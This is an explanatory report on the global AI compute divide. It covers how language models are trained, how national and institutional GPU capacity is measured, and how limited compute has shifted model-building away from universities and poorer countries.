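# The compute divide: training and fine-tuning AI models outside wealthy countries

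## What it takes to build a language model, and what the compute divide is

The compute divide is the gap between institutions or countries that have enough specialised chips to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models and those that do not. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, and it depends on how many chips someone has, how fast they are and how long they run. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A university in Nairobi or a ministry in Dhaka can still use AI and build some of it. How much it can build depends on what the chips do and on the stages of developing a model.

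### Why one chip is not enough

A language model is a program that predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most of those multiplications are independent of one another, so a graphics processing unit, or GPU, can do thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

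Chip makers first sold GPUs for video games and animation. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) write in *The De-democratization of AI* that AI researchers began using GPUs in the late 2000s, and that GPUs suddenly became popular after a program trained on them won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Until then, they argue, nearly everyone in the field used the same general-purpose hardware and competed mostly on ideas. People now use "GPU" loosely for any AI chip or accelerator, including the ones that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

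Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit format common in training. Real runs reach only a fraction of that speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for training on the H800, a close relative of the H100. At 25% of peak, one H100 would take about 128 years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is modest by 2026 standards. A thousand H100s would take 47 days if they lost nothing by working together. Either way, the run uses about 1.1 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, and providers rent out and allocate compute in this unit.

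Memory is the other reason to use many chips. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips must also store the latest correction to each parameter and a running record of earlier ones. So engineers split the model, the text or both across many GPUs, which then have to exchange partial results at every step. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Denain and Wu allow for this in their estimate by assuming that the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but weaker memory and slower links, reaches less of that peak. A thousand GPUs scattered over forty university departments therefore cannot do the work of a thousand in one well-connected data center, and the number of chips in a country is a poor guide to what it could train.

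### Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters as it processes very large amounts of text, often trillions of word fragments (tokens). This is the stage that requires hundreds or thousands of linked GPUs running for weeks with few interruptions. In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model further on new text, usually in a language it handles badly.

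Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task using far fewer examples than the original training, sometimes a few thousand. It may take only hours on one GPU, especially with LoRA, which saves memory by keeping the model's weights fixed and training small added matrices.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. A single answer takes little compute, and a server needs only enough GPU memory to hold the model. But every question takes more compute, for as long as anyone uses the service. The compute used per answer has also been rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics, coding and science to "reasoning systems", which use extra compute on intermediate steps before they reply. Anyone who plans to rent GPUs competes with the demand for tokens, which seemed to be growing much faster than the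 world's capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026).

Training now involves inference too. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Denain and Wu call this stage inference-heavy and assume that it uses a smaller share of a chip's peak performance than pretraining does.

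The training run that produces a released model is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu compared three companies, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and their own earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |
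| MiniMax | $141 million | late 2024 to autumn 2025 | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. On these figures, the compute bill for developing a model is four to ten times the bill for its final training run, so a ministry that uses a headline training cost as its budget can badly underestimate the total.

A latecomer should need fewer experiments, since it can read what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies, and planners of a national model shouldn't count on these savings.

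### Five levels of doing it yourself

An institution that wants a working model can stop at any of five levels, each giving it more control and requiring more hardware than the one before.

1. Calling a commercial API. An API is an interface through which a customer sends text to a model on its owner's servers and pays by use. The institution controls what it sends and what it does with the answers, and it needs an internet connection and a budget but no GPUs.
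2. Hosting an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The institution controls which version runs and where its data stay, and it must own or rent enough GPUs for inference: one for a small model, a full server or more for the largest.
3. Fine-tuning an open-weight model. The institution also controls how the model behaves on its own task, and it needs examples of that task and one or a few GPUs for hours or days.
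4. Continuing a model's pretraining. The institution can now change which languages and subjects the model knows well, and it needs a large body of text and a linked group of GPUs for days or weeks.
5. Training from scratch. The institution controls everything, from the choice of text to the size of the model and the licence on it, and it must pay for a cluster and for all the experiments that come before the final run.

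None of these requires owning chips. MiniMax trains its own models and, according to Denain and Wu, gets all of its research compute from cloud services.

Hosting, fine-tuning and continued pretraining all start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, made this point about the open-source projects of the time, most of which would have had little to work on if Meta had not released its Llama models. Developers have kept releasing capable open-weight models since then. *The Epoch Brief* found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. That delay matters little to a hospital that wants to sort referral letters. The larger risk for the hospital is that the company behind its base model stops releasing new models or changes the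 licence.

### Where the phrases come from

The term "compute divide" comes from Ahmed and Wahed, in a paper revised on 22 October 2020. They meant the "uneven distribution in access to computing power" between large technology firms and non-elite universities, those outside the top 50 in the QS World University Rankings. Their definition does not distinguish between countries. They counted papers at 57 computer science conferences and found that after 2012 large firms and elite universities gained ground in AI, while universities ranked from 201 to 500 lost ground. The evidence linking this shift to compute is weaker. It rests on an analysis of the words in the papers, and Ahmed and Wahed say that compute explains the divergence only in part, since the firms also had private data and the money to hire professors away.

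Ahmed and Wahed write that even elite universities, like mid-tier ones, lack the compute and large datasets that firms have, and that elite ones make up for it partly by collaborating with those firms. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind that cost an estimated $35 million to train. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab, which they describe as the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90 million.

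The terms "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor" are newer. On 28 August 2023, Patel and Nishball described "a crowd we are dubbing the GPU-Poor" in the newsletter of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. A few months later, the podcast Latent Space credited their essay with coining the terms. The GPU-rich were a handful of firms with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, where a single researcher might get hundreds or thousands for a side project. The GPU-poor included Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the data company Databricks, Europe's startups and the government-backed European supercomputer Jules Verne, all of them in rich countries.

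Patel and Nishball scorned how the GPU-poor spent their time, particularly fine-tuning models on GPUs with too little memory, though they allowed that gaming GPUs are fine for learning and experimenting. Their threshold of 20,000 H100s is now small next to the largest compute budgets. Running that many all year takes 175 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $260 million to $530 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. That is roughly 95 to 190 times as much. Even companies on that scale rent capacity, as Anthropic and Google both do from SpaceX.

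Later writers extended the term "compute divide" to differences between countries. In *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025), for example, Winsta cites Ahmed and Wahed for the phrase, then sorts the world into a "Compute North", a "Compute South" and "Compute Deserts". His comparison is illustrative and is weak evidence about any one country, but the wider meaning has lasted and is justified. Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of the world's AI compute capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026).

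The two gaps overlap only partly. India's government subsidises time on a public pool of GPUs for startups and researchers, so a student in Chennai may have better access to GPUs than one at a small teaching college in Ohio. But the student in Ohio usually has a richer employer, a steadier power supply and a credit card that cloud companies accept.

### Which countries count as "outside wealthy countries"

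Here, "outside wealthy countries" means in economies that the World Bank does not class as high-income. The bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person in the previous year. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) reproduces the thresholds below, which apply until June 2027.

| Group | Income per person, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Mozambique, Rwanda, Uganda |
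| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, South Africa |
| High | above $14,375 | Chile, Saudi Arabia, United States |

Roughly 130 economies fall below the high-income threshold. Six of them changed income group in July 2026, but none became high-income, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026). Two of the six, Jordan and Togo, moved largely because of better statistics. Jordan's economy turned out to be nearly 10% larger than earlier estimates, and Togo's population nearly 12% smaller.

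An income threshold is a crude measure of a country's access to chips. Chile, Uruguay and Costa Rica are above the threshold, but their region has very little AI compute, and their experience is often as instructive as that of Peru or Colombia.

The Gulf states are harder to classify. The World Bank puts all six (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) in the high-income group, but writers on AI policy tend to count them in the Global South, a loose political term for countries outside the established centres of wealth and rule-making. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) group Saudi Arabia and the Emirates with India and Brazil as states that seek technological and regulatory autonomy, but warn that India, Brazil and the Emirates have vastly different means from Fiji. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has allocated more than $40 billion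 to AI, and Brookings notes that many countries in the Global South have nothing like the resources to do the same. A Gulf programme can show what state money buys, but it is little help to a ministry that has to choose between GPUs and school laptops.

China fits even less well. Its income per person was $14,230 in 2025, just $145 short of the high-income line, according to China Daily's *A road out of middle-income trap* (2026), so by the bank's rule it is a middle-income country like Brazil. The International Monetary Fund calls it an "emerging and developing economy", according to Defense.info's *China's Developing Country Status*. But Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Measured by chips, China is therefore on the same side of the divide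 as the United States. To a university in Accra, a Chinese developer is mainly a supplier of models to download. Occasionally, when one lists its shares, it also provides rare real figures on what building a model costs.

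## Measuring how much computing power a country or institution has

Estimates of how far China trails the United States, and how far Kenya trails both, depend on what researchers count. There is no public register of AI chips. Chip makers report their revenue but seldom name their customers, and cloud companies keep the number of GPUs at each site confidential. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from the largest cloud companies, and none would or could give a figure. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence from customs records, company accounts, questionnaires and the options listed on cloud providers' websites.

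Many estimates of computing power use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's peak 8-bit speed, so a newer Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an A100 from 2020 as about a third of one. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so two clusters with the same score can differ a good deal in what they can train.

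### Where the chips end up

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so customs records there cover most of the world's supply. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch AI based its national estimates of computing power on these records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, from Germany and Japan to the whole of Africa, share the remaining 18%. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

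Customs records from the two sides of a border do not always agree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. An error of that size barely changes the estimate for the United States, but for a country that imports a few hundred GPUs a year, a single shipment that a reseller sends elsewhere could badly distort it.

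A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. A Brazilian startup can rent GPUs in Virginia, and a data center in Johor may serve customers in Shanghai.

### Who owns them

To estimate who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI first estimates how many Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. It then divides them among buyers using financial disclosures, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. By these estimates, the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

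These figures count chips by owner rather than by user, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, so the chips they use are listed under Microsoft, Oracle, Google or Amazon. Similarly, eight GPUs that a university in Dhaka rents from Amazon count as Amazon's. If the university buys them instead, they are included in a remainder that nobody breaks down by country.

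Ownership also matters to governments that pay for data centers at home, because the company that runs a data center may be subject to another country's courts. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched 193 countries and found 775 data center projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value, mostly in a narrower group of countries such as Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh.

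The true American share is probably higher than 48%. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the share could be as high as 84%. They also use money as a proxy for compute, and their data end in the third quarter of 2024 and mix existing projects with planned ones.

### Why China's share comes out anywhere from 5% to 15%

Epoch AI has itself published three different figures for China, and all three can be reasonable answers to slightly different questions.

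| China's share | When | What it measures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Leading AI chips that Chinese companies own | Smuggled chips, and compute rented abroad |
| About 10% | Since 2022 | Compute that ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips | Compute rented abroad |
| 15% | May 2025 | Performance of known GPU clusters in China | Most of the world's clusters |

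Smuggling could explain much of the difference between the first two figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 5% share for China would be about 860,000. Adding the smuggled chips raises that share to about 9% at the median estimate, with a range of 7% to 14%.

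The 15% figure comes from a list of individual clusters that covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The list probably misses many of the chips that American cloud companies spread across ordinary data centers for inference, which would overstate China's share. But Chinese operators disclose little, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in the same data as lower bounds. The 15% figure is also the oldest of the three, and China's share has been falling.

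China's share is higher still, 18% according to 何, when measured by the number of chips instead of their speed, because China relies more on slower chips. None of these estimates includes the foreign data centers that Chinese firms rent, a practice American export rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes. Any share quoted for China should therefore come with its date and a note on whether it covers chips owned, chips located in the country or only known clusters.

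### Which countries have a cloud region with GPUs

Cloud companies may hide how many GPUs they have, but they have to tell customers where they can rent them. They divide their services into regions, each a group of linked data centers. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the websites and customer menus of six providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to see which Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had GPUs.

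They then sorted the world into three groups:

- Compute North: countries that host chips suited to training, which in 2023 meant the A100 or H100.
- Compute South: countries whose chips are more useful for running finished models, in practice the V100 from 2017.
- Compute Desert: countries with no public cloud AI compute at all.

The names Compute North and Compute South suggest rich and poor countries, but the categories match wealth only loosely. Based on the chips in the 2023 census, 17 countries belong to the Compute North, including India, which qualifies because it has a single cloud region with A100s. Switzerland and Taiwan are in the Compute South, along with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Belgium, Norway and the United Arab Emirates had cloud regions without GPUs, so they are in the Compute Desert, as is Chad.

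*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeats their earlier census with nine providers that make up about 70% of the market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries could support training and nine only inference. Most press reports, including The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* and the New York Times article reproduced in The Living Library's *The Global A.I. Divide*, give the number of countries as 32. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

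In the later census, Brazil was the only South American country with AI compute in a public cloud, and South Africa was the only African one. Two years earlier, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a cloud region with V100 chips. Either the providers withdrew these old chips or the researchers stopped counting them. Either choice would be reasonable, but a policymaker comparing the two maps could easily conclude, mistakenly, that three data centers had closed.

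The biggest limit of this method is that it records whether a chip is on offer, not how many there are. In 2023 China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, but these counts don't show which country had more capacity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has since automated the work by querying providers' systems directly and giving each location the tier of its best GPU. The OECD puts everything from Nvidia's A40 to its B300 in the top tier, so a site with a handful of older workstation-class chips scores the same as one with thousands of new ones.

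The other problem is incomplete coverage. Oracle plans one cloud region in Kenya and two in Morocco, according to S&P Global (2026), but the OECD's data do not yet include Oracle, so Kenya could gain GPUs and still appear blank on the map. The Oxford census also leaves out university machines, government supercomputers, companies' private clusters and local providers such as Cassava Technologies.

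The OECD counted public clouds because small firms, universities and public agencies can all use them and because the evidence is open and cheap to collect, according to its report *The geography of AI compute*. Such a count helps show whether a hospital can rent a GPU while keeping patient data in the country. It is a much weaker measure of whether people in a country can get compute. The Kenyan startups Qhala and Amini, for example, rent GPUs overseas and work at night, when prices are lower, according to The Decoder.

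### Asking the people who use them

Finding out how many GPUs researchers can get, and how long they wait for them, requires asking them. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five, and only five respondents (10%) had access to H100s. The sample is too small to compare countries, so the survey is mainly useful as a realistic picture of what "academic hardware" means.

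The team then tested which models such hardware can pretrain. They wrote a benchmark that times a given model on given GPUs and searches for the fastest settings, including ways to save memory by recomputing intermediate results or moving some data off the GPU. The experiments used about 2,000 GPU-hours in total, so the longer training times are projections from short runs.

Khandelwal and colleagues' best-known result is that four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, an open research model with a billion parameters, in 15 days, or 60 GPU-days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 60 GPU-days would cost about $2,200 to $4,300, which many university departments could afford.

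The four-GPU result depends on using H100s, which nine in ten of the respondents did not have. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, and Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. To finish in 60 GPU-days, each GPU must sustain about 350 trillion FLOP a second. That is more than an A100's peak of 312 trillion, but about 35% of an H100's peak. On A100s running at the same share of peak, the four-GPU run would take about seven weeks, which is slow but still possible for a doctoral student.

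The survey claim that policy documents on Africa repeat most often is that only 5% of the continent's AI practitioners have enough compute. It comes from the United Nations Development Programme, which published it in 2024 under the headline "Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs", drawing on work with Zindi, a platform where African data scientists compete to solve problems. The 5% refers to people who already work on AI, not to countries, universities or chips. How much compute they need depends on what they are trying to build, and a student who wants to fine-tune a small model needs far less than a startup training a speech system for Hausa. The headline also gives no sample size. The figure is fair evidence that most practitioners in that community felt short of compute. It is sometimes misquoted as "Africa has 5% of the compute it needs", a claim for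 which it is poor evidence.

### Two traps: announced clusters and exaflops

Some country rankings show far more computing power for latecomers than the sources above. One from Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, puts France fifth with 2.4 million H100-equivalents and nearly a million chips. Its top ten countries have a total of 79 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the AI Index's figure of 17.1 million for the entire world.

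Voronoi's figures mistakenly count planned clusters from Epoch AI's list, which marks each site as existing or planned. Four French sites on the list add up to about 2.4 million H100-equivalents and 920,000 chips, almost exactly Voronoi's figures, and all four are planned to open in 2028. The list also includes a campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100-equivalents, due in 2030, with a note that the number is a very rough guess based on the site's power supply. That is more than the whole world had installed at the end of 2025. Stargate UAE, listed separately at 2.5 million, is part of the same campus, so adding up all the entries counts some of it twice.

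Two quick checks can reveal errors in a ranking like this. Its total should not exceed the world's stock of computing power, and the electricity use it implies should be plausible. Voronoi's top ten would draw about 55 gigawatts, while the AI Index puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts.

Voronoi also converts its 79 million H100-equivalents to "about 79 exaflops", which is too low by a factor of a thousand. An exaflop here means 10¹⁸ operations a second, which takes about a thousand H100s. Such mistakes are easy to make because few people have a feel for the unit. Differences in numerical precision add to the confusion. Scientific supercomputers traditionally report speed in 64-bit arithmetic, most AI training uses 16-bit or a mixture, and chip makers often advertise speed in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster and suits inference.

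The exaflop figure for South Africa's 400-GPU Stratos Lab cluster depends on the chip, the number format and whether the chip is assumed to skip many multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises 144 petaflops, or 0.144 exaflops, for a server with eight B200s, counting in 4-bit and assuming the skipping. If the cluster uses B200s, its total on that basis is 7.2 exaflops. Without the skipping, it is 3.6 in 4-bit, 1.8 in 8-bit and 0.9 in the 16-bit format common in training. With H100s, the 16-bit figure would be 0.4.

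| How the speed of 400 B200s is stated | Exaflops | Days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% of that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 7.2 | 6 |
| 8-bit | 1.8 | 26 |
| 16-bit | 0.9 | 51 |

Only the last row is useful for planning a conventional training run. A ministry that estimates training time from the headline speed would expect the model in one week, but the run would take seven. When a press release mentions several exaflops from a few hundred GPUs, it helps to ask for the number and model of the chips and recalculate the total.

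Lists of traditional supercomputers have a different fault, because owners choose whether to submit their machines. The World Bank found that in June 2025 high-income countries had 97% of the capacity in the Top500 ranking. Middle-income countries other than China and India, which have 48% of the world's population, had 1%. China had 32% of the listed machines in a 2023 OECD analysis, but by June 2025 all countries outside the high-income group together had only 14%. Chinese centers still had their computers but had largely stopped submitting them.

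### A worked example: 2,000 GPUs

A country with a national cluster of 2,000 GPUs can calculate its share of the world's compute by converting the chips into H100-equivalents and dividing by the world total of 17.1 million.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | 2,000 chips | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 630 | 0.004% |
| H100 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.012% |
| B200 | 2.3 | 4,500 | 0.027% |

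If the 2,000 GPUs are H100s, the country has about 1/8,500 of the total. The type of chip changes that share sevenfold, so a GPU count is a poor measure of computing power unless it specifies the chip.

The world total is uncertain. Stanford HAI bases its estimate on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. In its chart, the total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, most likely because the fourth-quarter figures were incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million is about a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total closer to 20 million. Dividing by that total gives 0.010% instead of 0.012%, a difference that should not affect any decision.

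The date of measurement matters more. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales for the whole of 2026 grow at that rate, the world will have about 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and the same 2,000 H100s will be under 0.005% of it, less than half their share a year earlier.

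A country of 50 million people has about 0.6% of the world's population, and the same share of the world's compute would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster has 2% of that. This share is a poor measure of usefulness, which also depends on how the chips are connected. At 25% of peak speed, all 2,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks if fast links join them. If they were split into 50 separate groups of 40, any one group would need more than three years.

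### A checklist for an institution measuring itself

1. List the GPUs that work today, by model and memory. Leave out anything on order, and keep a separate list for it with delivery dates.
2. Convert the list to H100-equivalents using 16-bit speeds, and write down the date. Ignore any figure in exaflops unless it states the precision.
3. Find the largest number of GPUs that one job can use at once over fast links. This limits pretraining far more than the total does.
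4. Take the GPU-hours that users actually received last year from the scheduler's log. A cluster of 64 GPUs offers about 560,000 hours a year. If its occupancy, the share of hours in which the chips are in use, is 60%, users get about 336,000. Among 120 researchers that is 2,800 hours each, just short of two runs like Pythia-1B if the chips are H100s.
5. Record the typical wait for a job and the longest time a job may run. Low occupancy with long waits usually points to a problem with the rules or the software, and buying more chips will not fix it.
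6. Add rented GPU-hours on a separate line, with the provider, the country where the chips are, and the date the contract or credits run out.
7. Ask a sample of users what they gave up trying to do for lack of compute, and report how many people answered.

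## What the gap changes about who does AI research

Researchers with few GPUs still publish a great deal of AI research, but they have mostly stopped pretraining large models, which limits what they can check, change or build for their own languages. Counts of papers, models and hardware support both points, although people often cite one set of counts as if it disproved the other point.

### How universities lost ground after 2012

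Deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all of today's AI, took off after the ImageNet contest of 2012. Ahmed and Wahed studied how this changed who published AI research, using 171,394 papers. Few people had expected deep learning's rise, and it transformed AI conferences while barely affecting other computer science conferences, such as those on software engineering. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used trends at the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have presented at AI conferences without that rise, then compared the estimates with the actual numbers.

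| Group | Papers a year at each AI conference, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | 5 fewer |

This is a large change for the firms, which averaged only 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. The universities' losses are measured against the estimate, so a university in the lower groups could have published more than it did in 2011 and still show a loss. The lowest group ends at rank 500, so the study leaves out nearly every university in Africa.

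Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted models instead of papers. From 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their time. University labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers built 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest language-style model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences using supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its training took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model.

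State money can offset some of this. Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models from outside industry, and Besiroglu and colleagues describe the support from government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as unrivalled.

Elsewhere, universities turned to work that their hardware allowed. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that anyone could download. The number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the total. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields. A 10% rise in compute-related words in the abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.8% fall in language modelling. The word list is a noisy measure of compute because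 it includes "size", "days" and "memory", and the small size of these falls suggests a gradual shift.

### Who builds notable models now

Universities' share of model-building has fallen further since then. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of models that set records, drew many citations or made history. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies built 87, universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only large models and used stricter criteria, so their 10% is not directly comparable with this 1%, though the direction is clear enough.

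The count of one university model understates what universities contribute. Epoch AI labels a model a collaboration only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), so a model with four professors among fifty authors counts as an industry model. This probably explains how Tsinghua University in Beijing had a part in four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois in three.

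The United States had 50 notable models in 2025, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, most likely because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list. In both counts, China is the only country named that the World Bank does not class as high-income.

Publishing is much more widely spread than model-building, as India's figures show.

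| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Share of the world's AI papers, 2024 | Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 7.3% | 46 |
| China | 30 | 17.8% | 41 |
| India | none shown | 7.6% | 4 |

Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of the papers, so India may not be ahead of the United States. India is at least in the same range, yet it does not appear in the chart of notable models. Africa's position is weaker on both measures. Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.8% of AI papers in 2024, and Latin America and the Caribbean produced 1.2%. Excluding papers from unknown regions raises those shares to only 1.3% and 1.9%. The count also covers only papers in English, so it misses some work in Portuguese and Spanish.

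Epoch AI's list of notable models is good evidence of who builds large and influential models, but not of who builds useful ones. A Hausa speech model that a clinic in Kano used every day might never make the list, because it would set no record and draw few citations.

### Do more GPUs make for more influential research?

If hardware decided everything, papers from well-equipped teams should dominate the citations. Two recent studies tested this and found a real but modest link.

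Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. They identified 5,889 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt, and used a language model to extract hardware details from these papers. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median paper used four GPUs and had five authors. The mean was 46 GPUs because a few projects used very large clusters.

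Universities and companies reported similar amounts of hardware. Only papers on pretraining reported significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers that used more compute tended to have more citations, and the link was clearer when Hao and colleagues measured the total speed of the chips instead of their number. They also compared accepted papers with 613 that were rejected by the ICLR conference or withdrawn. The unsuccessful papers used somewhat less hardware on average, but the two groups looked very similar overall. This comparison can't support Hao and colleagues' conclusion that more GPU power makes publication at top venues more likely.

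Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from the three main conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Only 5,360 of them gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by their peak 16-bit speed. The median rose from 91 trillion FLOP a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the peak of four A100s. A set-up of that size fits Hao and colleagues' typical paper and is within reach of many departments in middle-income countries.

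Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84% to 90% of all GPU capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. On average, these papers had 21 to 36 times the GPU capability of the others but only 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations.

Some of that advantage comes from the subject or the team, so Chen and colleagues compared papers allowing for year, conference, topic, team size and number of institutions. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.8. That is the difference between ranking 50th out of 100 papers on a topic and ranking 46th or 47th. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in rank. When papers were ranked across a wider field, the gain shrank to 1.3 points and could be zero.

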